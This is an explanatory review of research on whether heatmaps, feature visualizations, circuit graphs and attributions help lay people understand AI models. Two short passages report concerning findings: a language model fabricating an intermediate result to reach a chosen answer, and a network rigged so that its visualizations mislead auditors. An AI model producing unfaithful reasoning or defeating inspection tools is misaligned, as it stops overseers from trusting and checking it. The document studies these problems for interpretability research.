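# Whether pictures and plain-English explanations help people understand how an AI reasons

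## What is being explained, and what counts as understanding it?

Researchers in the overlapping fields of explainable AI and interpretability try to show people why an AI model produced a particular output. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, and nobody can read a model's reasons directly from them. Researchers therefore convert what happens inside a model into something people can look at, such as a coloured picture, a diagram or a sentence. Engineers use these explanations to find faults. Many researchers also hope that lay people can follow them, which here means anyone without training in machine learning, including surgeons and judges.

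It is hard to test whether an explanation helps people understand how an AI reasons, because a reader may find the explanation clear and still draw wrong conclusions from it, or may understand it perfectly even though it describes the model inaccurately.

### From input to output

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. It converts the text to numbers, which a series of layers then transforms. The list of numbers the model computes at any one point is called an activation. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks a high-scoring one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Image classifiers work in a broadly similar way, but they take in pixels and output a category such as "dog".

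Single numbers in an activation are rarely meaningful. The usual reason, given by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is that one neuron, the basic unit of the network, typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to a recognisable pattern, such as mentions of a country. An input feature, by contrast, is one item of the data that a model receives about a case, such as an applicant's number of loans.

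Explanations differ in how much of this process they cover. Some cover only the input, giving each word or pixel an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. A heatmap displays those scores as colours. Other explanations describe one feature, either in a sentence or, for vision models, through a feature visualization, a synthetic image computed to activate one unit strongly. A circuit graph shows how several features influence each other in producing an output. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. The trace is part of the model's output, so getting one doesn't require measuring anything inside the model.

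### One prompt, three explanations

Suppose researchers use three different tools to explain why a model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The heatmap colours the five words of the prompt. "France" might be dark red, with 60% of the total attribution, "capital" paler, with 30%, and the other words almost white. A reader learns that the output depended on the country and on the request for a capital, but not how the model got from those words to "Paris". The same colours would fit both a model that has stored the whole sentence as a stock phrase and one that combines a country with a question about it.

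The circuit graph has boxes for "France" and "capital". An arrow leads from "capital" to a box labelled "say a capital", and arrows from that box and from "France" lead to "say Paris". The diagram shows this route but leaves out most of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who call their version an attribution graph, first build a replacement model out of 30 million features that approximately reproduces the original model's activations. For one prompt, they trace the influence between active features, delete whatever contributes little to the output, and merge related features into single boxes by hand. The full graph also includes the replacement model's errors, as nodes that nobody can interpret. The graph cannot explain the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from word to word, because the method takes them as given.

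A one-sentence description of the "France" feature might read "responds to mentions of France and French institutions". This is the easiest of the three to read, but it omits how strongly the feature was active, what else activates it, and whether it helped produce "Paris". Researchers write such labels after looking at texts on which a feature is active, and the labels are rough. For example, one feature that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to law and government in that state, which has little to do with the question they were studying.

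In a real example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Texas isn't mentioned in the prompt, so a heatmap of the words couldn't show it. The graph showed Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, along with a direct connection that skips the step. To check this on the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, but the example was chosen from the method's successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

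### Attribution in numbers

Attribution has a simple exact form when a model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The contribution of input feature *i* is then

contribution of *i* = weight of *i* × (value of *i* − average value of *i*).

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives this formula by assuming that the input features are independent of one another.

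Suppose a lender starts every credit score at 60, adds 0.5 for every thousand euros of yearly income, subtracts 8 for every open loan, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has two loans and scores 64. One applicant, who earns 36,000 euros and has five loans, scores 38 and is refused.

| Input feature | Weight | This applicant | Average | Contribution |
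|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 0.5 | 36 | 40 | −2 |
| Open loans | −8 | 5 | 2 | −24 |

The contributions sum to −26, which is the predicted score of 38 minus the average score of 64. The French survey *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020) shows that the contributions in a linear model always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Even this small table is easy to misread. An applicant with two loans would get a loan contribution of zero, although the model penalises each of that person's loans as heavily as anyone else's. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the average applicant had four loans, the contribution of −24 would shrink to −8 without any change to the model.

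In a nonlinear model, the effect of one input feature depends on the others, so its contribution can't be calculated by multiplying it by a single weight. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, starts from the average prediction, reveals the input features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages those changes over every possible order. With pictures and text, someone must also decide what to put in place of a missing part. LIME, an older method, replaces a missing patch of an image with the average of neighbouring pixels. A different replacement can produce a different heatmap for the same model and image.

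### Four ways to measure understanding

Perceived understanding is the easiest kind to measure. Researchers ask people how well they understand, usually on a rating scale. These ratings matter if the aim is satisfaction, but people often believe they understand something better than they do.

Comprehension questions have right answers. For the refused applicant, one might be "Which input feature lowered the score most?" A correct answer shows that the person can read the table, but it doesn't necessarily show much more, since they only have to pick out the largest number.

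Forward simulation asks people to use an explanation to predict what the model will do on a new input. For example, they might be asked whether the lender will approve someone with 45,000 euros and three loans. A careful reader can work this out from the table. Five thousand euros above average adds 2.5 points and one loan above average removes 8, so the score is 64 + 2.5 − 8 = 58.5, which is enough for approval. Making this prediction requires a working understanding of the model, at least for the kind of case in the test.

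The fourth measure is whether people detect the model's errors. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier labelled a husky as a wolf, and the explanation highlighted the snow in the background. Anyone who knows that snow doesn't distinguish wolves from dogs can see that this is a fault, and that it may affect other pictures too. Detecting errors therefore depends on knowledge of the world as well as on the explanation, and a person could be good at it but poor at predicting the model's ordinary outputs.

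An explanation can raise scores on one of these measures without raising them on another. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions algorithm. Explanations that showed how the algorithm worked improved people's measured understanding of it, but not how well they felt they understood it. Xuan and colleagues also find that researchers have not agreed on what comprehension consists of. Some studies ask people to identify influential input features and others ask them to derive outputs, so two papers that both report better "understanding" may have measured different abilities.

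### What a score is worth

Suppose that people who have seen an explanation predict the lender's decisions correctly 70% of the time. With two possible answers, guessing averages 50%, and someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest averages 70%. With four possible answers, the same score would imply knowing about 60%. If the lender approves eight applicants in ten, a participant can score even higher, 80%, by answering "approve" every time, without understanding how the lender decides.

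People can also answer some questions from their own knowledge. Almost anyone would guess that extra loans lower a credit score, or how a model will complete "The capital of Italy is". A study therefore needs a second, randomly assigned group that answers the same questions about the same cases without the explanation. The difference between the groups is the best estimate of what the explanation added. A stricter study gives the second group an uninformative explanation of similar length, in case having something to read makes people more careful or more confident. Xuan and colleagues mention an experiment by Eiband and colleagues that tested how such "placebic" explanations affect trust.

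A study reveals little about an explanation if its questions are too easy or too hard. If people without the explanation already get 95% right, the explanation can add at most five points, so a finding of no gain mostly shows that the questions were easy. Questions that nobody can answer are just as uninformative. Useful questions are ones where common sense and the explanation lead to different predictions. With the France prompt, researchers could ask what the model will output once they suppress its "France" features. Readers of the circuit graph have grounds to expect the name of another capital, much as Lindsey and colleagues got other state capitals when they suppressed "Dallas". Readers of the heatmap have much less basis for a prediction.

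### Clear explanations and faithful ones

All four measures concern the reader. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, so researchers have to test it separately, for instance by altering features and observing how the output changes.

People can misread a faithful explanation. The refused applicant could truthfully be told "with two fewer loans, you would have been approved", because the score would then have been 54. The applicant may conclude that income did not matter, but an extra 24,000 euros of income would also have led to approval. Xuan and colleagues studied such mistakes with 200 participants, using models simple enough to inspect so that the explanations were faithful by construction. The types of explanation that people understood best were also the ones from which they most readily drew unsupported conclusions.

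People can also understand an explanation that is unfaithful. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had a target answer for a problem, made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Someone could follow every line of such written reasoning and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Specialists face the same risk. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to two research teams that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same task, though both explanations appeared valid.

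A more faithful explanation can be harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and nobody could take in such a graph at a glance. How much to cut depends on the reader. In Broniatowski's example of a car's "check engine" light, a mechanic may want to know that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the driver needs to know to take the car to a mechanic.

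Lay readers matter because models help decide whether they get credit, work or insurance, and European law entitles them to explanations they can use. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract worth ten euros a month. The court held that under EU data protection law the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and that merely handing over an algorithm is not intelligible enough. Yet the algorithm might be the most faithful explanation possible. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based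 on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, unless another EU law already provides such a right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Article 86 will therefore probably have little practical effect before then.

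## Can people read pictures of a network's internal parts?

A person looking at a feature visualization has to work out from the picture what the unit responds to. This requires no caption or mathematics, so it seems like something anyone could do. Since 2020, several teams have measured how often people get it right.

### How software makes the picture

The software first feeds the network an image of random noise. For every pixel, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the chosen unit's activation, then shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions. It repeats this hundreds of times without changing the network's weights. This is a form of gradient ascent.

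Without restraint, it tends to end in fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add a penalty for images that look unnatural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as finding the image *x* with the highest value of

A(*x*) − λ × R(*x*).

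Each image *x* is scored by A(*x*) − λR(*x*), where A(*x*) is the unit's activation, R(*x*) measures how unnatural the image is (for instance, how much neighbouring pixels differ), and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose a speckled image has an activation of 12 and an R of 10, while a smoother image with visible ears and a snout has an activation of 5 and an R of 1. The speckled image scores higher when λ = 0.1 (11 against 4.9), but the smoother one scores higher when λ = 1 (4 against 2).

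In this example, the ears and snout come from the network, and the smoothness comes from the penalty. A viewer who concludes that the unit responds most to soft outlines is mistaking an effect of R for a property of the unit. A penalty like this can also remove sharp edges that the unit does respond to. Many methods also rotate, shift or crop the image during the search, so only patterns that survive these changes remain. Others search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. Those results look the most realistic, but Fel and colleagues point out that nobody can then separate the studied network's contribution from the generator's.

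A picture of a unit is a compromise between what activates the unit most and what a person can make sense of. The best-known method, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, relies on random changes to the image to make it legible. When Fel and colleagues left these changes out, the images raised one classifier's target scores to 12.4 instead of 3.2, but looked less like photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

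*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested Olah's method on units inside GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. This is close to forward simulation, except that people predict one unit's activation rather than the model's output.

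The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with this kind of network. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident with the photographs. With no reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

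The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people. Participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs when given the same eighteen reference images, and 64% and 73% when given a single strongly activating image. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = .44). If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in 44% of such experiments.

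That is encouraging for lay readers, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The task also depends more on careful looking than on knowledge of networks. Participants described comparing colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects, and the researchers admit they were often surprised when people chose correctly. Ratings of how intuitive the pictures were varied greatly from person to person, and the average was neutral.

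The choice of photographs made the task easier still. For each unit, the researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated it, then paired one from the bottom 20 with one from roughly the top 110. If the unit responds to dogs' faces, people might have to choose between a dog's face and an empty beach, and a vague idea that the unit has something to do with animals would be enough. A few participants said they worked by elimination, and found the answer obvious once they had spotted the photograph that activated the unit weakly. The researchers chose extremes to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

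In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how much people's scores depended on using the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. For two models, they instead used photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores with synthetic images fell close to chance and scores with photographs dropped sharply, even though an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. People had apparently learned to recognise a unit's most extreme triggers but knew much less about how it behaves on most images.

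That study mainly tested whether larger models are easier to read. There was some reason to hope so, since a network with more units might not need each one to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on nine models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model.

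### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

Defenders of synthetic images could reply that the images' real advantage is isolating which feature causes a part of the network to respond. Photographs of dogs contain eyes, fur and often grass, while a synthetic image might show that only the eyes matter. If so, people who have seen the image should be able to predict how the part will respond when the eyes are removed from a photograph.

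In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch over a different place, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. Four groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive spot all gave 66% or 67%.

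The pictures helped a little, but the synthetic ones had no advantage over the others. Careless crowd workers probably don't explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. Much of the score was also possible without the pictures, since always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63%.

### Correcting for guessing

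Guessing inflates these scores, as it did with the lender's yes-or-no decisions. If *p* is the proportion correct, the share of answers people know is *k* = 2*p* − 1, because *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

| Test | Reference images | Correct | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 experts | synthetic | 82% | 64% |
| | photographs | 92% | 84% |
| The same test, 23 experts and lay people | synthetic | 72% | 44% |
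| | photographs | 91% | 82% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, hidden patch | none | 60% | 20% |
| | synthetic | 67% | 34% |

The conversion assumes that people either know the answer or are equally likely to pick each option. That assumption fails in the hidden-patch test, where people who saw no reference images scored 60%, which converts to knowing 20% of the answers. A fairer calculation uses 60% as the baseline. Synthetic images raised the score to 67%, a gain of 7 of the 40 points still available, or about 18%.

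The original two-photograph test has the same problem. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, two of the nine models from the 2023 study, probably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 had looked easier to read, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but subtracting these baseline scores puts ViT-B/32 ahead. As a share of the points available above the baseline, the two models tie at about 57%.

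### A picture of something else

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined whether the pictures are faithful to the model, rather than how well people read them. They showed that someone with access to a model can make its pictures completely misleading.

One method for making feature visualizations misleading relies on the fact that they look different from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the finished image. The researchers added a small detector to GoogLeNet that tells the two apart with over 99% accuracy, and used it as a switch. When the network processed photographs, a chosen unit responded to feathers as before. During feature visualization, the switch passed on the signal from a doughnut unit instead, so the finished picture showed a doughnut. With a small modification, the researchers could produce the Mona Lisa. The network's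 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A viewer who correctly recognised the doughnut would still be wrong about what the unit normally does.

A company could in principle use this trick against an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that would ever be realistic. They also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In about the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic images and matching photographs produced activations no more alike than those for photographs of unrelated things. The similarity rose only in the last third.

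Knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its other values. Two units could both peak at the same synthetic image of a dog, while one responds moderately to every animal and the other responds to nothing else. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee a better prediction of its response to a new image than guessing the midpoint of those two activations.

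This statement is about guarantees, so it is compatible with people scoring well above chance on real networks. In practice, though, people can't tell from the picture of a unit alone whether that picture is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a network and other methods to confirm them, which seems right.

### Better pictures

One could object that these experiments tested an old method. Fel and colleagues developed a newer one, MACO, because Olah's produces unreadable images for many modern networks. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine grain. A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase determines where the light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in real photographs and changes only the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognize images. This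 prevents fine speckle from taking over the image and leaves no λ to tune. The drawback is that the overall balance of coarse and fine detail always comes from the photographs rather than the unit.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the hidden-patch task. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with seeing no pictures, which would raise a person's accuracy from, for example, 60% to 75%. Without an optional mask that fades out unimportant areas, the images multiplied the odds by 2.5. Olah's images produced no significant improvement over no pictures.

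This is good evidence that a better method can help people, but the test favoured MACO because it covered only units in the output layer, which stand for categories such as "peacock" or "broccoli". To use the picture, a participant mostly had to recognise a familiar object and check which copy of the photograph still showed it. Units deeper inside a network often don't match a named category. The study also had no group that saw ordinary photographs instead of MACO's images, so it doesn't show whether MACO works better than photographs, which beat Olah's images. Because MACO also searches for the image that activates a unit most, the proof by Geirhos and colleagues applies to it too.

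### What researchers show people now

By 2026 researchers had largely turned from single neurons to features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. They hope that each nonzero number stands for one recognisable thing. They now usually illustrate a feature with the photographs, or parts of photographs, that activate it most, a method that Borowski and colleagues included as a baseline.

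Researchers still use synthetic images, but combine them with other pictures. Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active in them. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. Neither task offered a wrong option that they could rule out. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the scores of the 377 participants ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for a model of similar size trained on labelled photographs. People can evidently learn something about these features, although the design makes it impossible to tell how much the synthetic image contributed. Participants also judged their own success poorly. In the description task, they were most confident about DINOv2, the model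 with the lowest click score.

A newer kind of picture starts from a real photograph instead of noise. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn one feature up or down and have another network convert the altered activations back into an image. In one example, photographs of birds suggested that a feature concerned pale tail feathers, but it could equally have concerned the tail's position or the bird being in flight. When the researchers turned the feature up, the tail became whiter, which suggests that the feature concerns colour. These pictures can also be unfaithful. For features of small image patches, the measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

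### AI judges in place of people

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This is one reason researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a program that completes the two-photograph test by choosing whichever photograph is more similar to any of the nine strongly activating ones. Zimmermann and colleagues later built their own similarity-based program, and Colin and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human results.

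The current judges are general-purpose AI models. Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra take the two-photograph test on 1,000 features, using pairs of photographs that looked alike overall. For bird photographs and one vision model, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 62.8% of the time with a written description, 66.3% with strongly activating photographs, 73.0% when weakly activating ones were added, and 74.8% when the reconstructed images were added too. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the descriptions, but an AI model still graded how well they matched the images.

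Automatic scores have not completely replaced studies with people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, checked their automatic score in a study with human users, but they note that research on sparse autoencoders for vision often omits such studies. To compute the score, one language model reads captions of image patches and proposes what a feature responds to, and the same or another model uses that proposal to predict the feature's activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. It did not correlate with the standard automatic measures, and those did not correlate with one another, so which features count as interpretable can depend on the measure used.

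An AI judge can show that a set of pictures contains enough information to tell two photographs apart, and it can compare many kinds of picture on thousands of features under the same conditions. Gu and colleagues' finding that weakly activating photographs add more than reconstructed ones would have been expensive to obtain from people. But a model's success doesn't show that a lay person could get the same information from the pictures. The model may know bird species that most people don't, and it doesn't tire after eighteen images. An AI judge also can't show whether people find a picture clear, or how experts and lay people differ.

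A model's score may not show how much an explanation helps people. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, found clear differences between explanation methods when people used them, but no clear ranking when they measured a classifier's accuracy under the same conditions. Their classifier was far simpler than today's AI judges, some of which agree with people on the material researchers have checked, but that agreement may not carry over to a new kind of picture. The reconstructed images raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score on the bird and car photographs by between one and two points, and only a test with human participants could show whether they help people more or less than that.

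## Do heatmaps help people predict a model or catch its mistakes?

A heatmap describes one output of a network for one image, unlike a feature visualization, which describes one unit across all images. Developers often show a heatmap beside a model's answer, hoping that people who see the colours in the wrong place will realise the model has made a mistake.

### How software computes the colours

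The simplest heatmap shows gradients, which measure how much the score for a category such as "dog" would change if each pixel in the photograph became slightly brighter. Pixels with larger changes get stronger colours. The result usually looks speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their maps.

Gradients only capture the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a pixel's brightness can range from 0 to 1, and the "dog" score rises from 0 to 10 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 10. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8, the gradient is zero, so the heatmap leaves the pixel blank, even though making it black would lower the score to 0.

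Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan addressed this problem in 2017 with integrated gradients, which compares the photograph with a baseline, often a black image:

attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*t*.

Here F is the category's score, *x* is the photograph and *b* is the baseline. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the photograph. The integral is the pixel's average gradient over the images along the way, and the formula multiplies it by how far the pixel is from its baseline value. In the example, the gradient is 20 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 after that, so it averages 12.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 10, the pixel's full effect. Like the lender's contributions, the attributions add up to a difference in scores, here between the photograph and the baseline. But a pixel that equals its baseline always gets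 zero, so with a black baseline, the blackest parts of a dog's nose get no colour, however much the model relies on them.

Most of the human tests include a third method, Grad-CAM, which starts from a late layer of the network. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a network in which that layer divides the image into a 10 × 10 grid and computes 1,024 numbers for each cell. Grad-CAM weights each of the 1,024 by how strongly it affects the category's score on average, then adds them up within each cell and discards negative totals. It then stretches the grid over the image, so its maps consist of soft blobs.

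### Where, but not what

Suppose two models distinguish kit foxes, which have very large ears, from red foxes, whose ears are black at the back. One model relies on the size of the ears and the other on their colour. Both correctly label a photograph of a kit fox, and both heatmaps highlight the ears. The models would disagree about a fox with small, pale ears, but nobody could predict this from the heatmaps. The heatmaps also don't show whether the second model relies on colour because of a real difference between the species or an accident of the training photographs.

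*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". Some influences have no location in the image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) notes that a photograph's overall contrast or brightness can affect the output, but a heatmap can't assign that effect to particular pixels. Absence is also hard to show. When a network fails to detect a cat, its heatmap for "cat" is usually almost blank.

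Viewers may also be unsure what a heatmap is meant to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) makes two distinctions. A map can explain why a model chose a category or why it chose that category over another, and it can apply to a narrow category or a broad group. Someone who mistakes one kind of map for another can misread an accurate map.

### Predicting the model

Colin and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 1,150 lay people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with a model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some groups saw heatmaps with the example photographs, but nobody saw them during the test, because a heatmap can give away the answer. One control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the model.

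There were three tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confused. For the two animal tasks, the researchers chose photographs so that the model was wrong half the time, which made knowing the animals useless for predicting its answers. Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the model's answers correctly this often:

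| Task | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradients) |

The husky result is impressive, and the control group shows that it wasn't just due to people having more to look at. But the husky task was also ideal for a heatmap. Once people notice that the colours are on the background, they can see the snow or grass for themselves, which is nearly the whole rule. In the leaf task, heatmaps pointed people who knew no botany to details such as veins and edges. In the fox task, none of the six methods helped.

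The researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike, as foxes' faces do. This fits the explanation that heatmaps show where the model is looking but not what it responds to there. The evidence is only a correlation across three tasks, since no group was told what the model responded to. Low faithfulness didn't explain the failure. A standard measure of faithfulness deletes the highlighted pixels and checks how far the model's score falls. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful to people.

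Alqaraawi and colleagues had earlier set a harder task, with a network that recognises 20 kinds of object. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For every photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12. Participants who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and the others 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = .045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, because the network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

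Participants did take in what the heatmaps showed. When they were asked what the network was sensitive to, 84% of their answers were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 55% in the group without heatmaps. But someone who knows that legs matter can't tell from that alone whether the network will recognise a horse whose legs are partly hidden, or how much its score would fall.

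*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with two other heatmap methods in an experiment with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Participants saw three photographs from a category, each with its heatmap. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that category, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. Their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Even with Grad-CAM, 37% of the predictions about single photographs were wrong. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so some of the correct predictions may have come from noticing that a photograph was blurred or unusual.

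Before the main task, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. The three groups were about equally satisfied with their maps and trusted them equally, so asking people which kind they liked would not have shown which kind helped most.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes. It ran 19 small studies with 950 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Many of the studies used photographs of birds, whose species few people can identify without help. In one study, participants saw a model's prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap and judged whether it was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. People also believed more than half of the wrong predictions when shown three other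 kinds of explanation, two of which compared parts of the bird with patches from training photographs. The researchers call this confirmation bias. However, no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so people might have been just as trusting without one.

A second task made it harder for participants to simply agree with the model. They saw four heatmaps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, and tried to pick the one for the correct species with the names hidden. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead to pick the species the model had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time on its wrong predictions. The heatmaps apparently contained some information about which species the model had chosen, but almost none about whether that choice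 was correct.

Alqaraawi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Across all groups, people predicted the network's behaviour correctly for 79% of the photographs it got right, 47% of its false detections and 37% of the animals it missed. People expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right for only 6 of the 14 photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the order of the photographs may have affected this comparison.

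Part of the problem may be that a model's mistakes produce sensible-looking heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two in Vietnam, with about 300,000 decisions per model. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, where a sensible reader would want it. Heatmaps for wrong findings were usually as plausible as those for correct ones. A model reports a disease that isn't there because something in the chest looks like the disease, so the heatmap highlights the chest whether the finding is right or wrong.

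The model's confidence was a better warning sign than the concentration of its heatmap. On the Vietnamese images, 56.6% of one model's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap slightly raised the error rate. No radiologists took part, and a radiologist might notice things that a concentration score misses, such as colours on the wrong lung.

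### Do heatmaps depend on the model at all?

A more basic objection is that some heatmaps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its heatmaps. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, this should change it drastically. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture with random weights. That method passes only positive gradients back through the network and tends to trace edges. A crisp outline of a dog can therefore look like evidence that the model recognises dogs, even though it mostly reflects the edges in the photograph.

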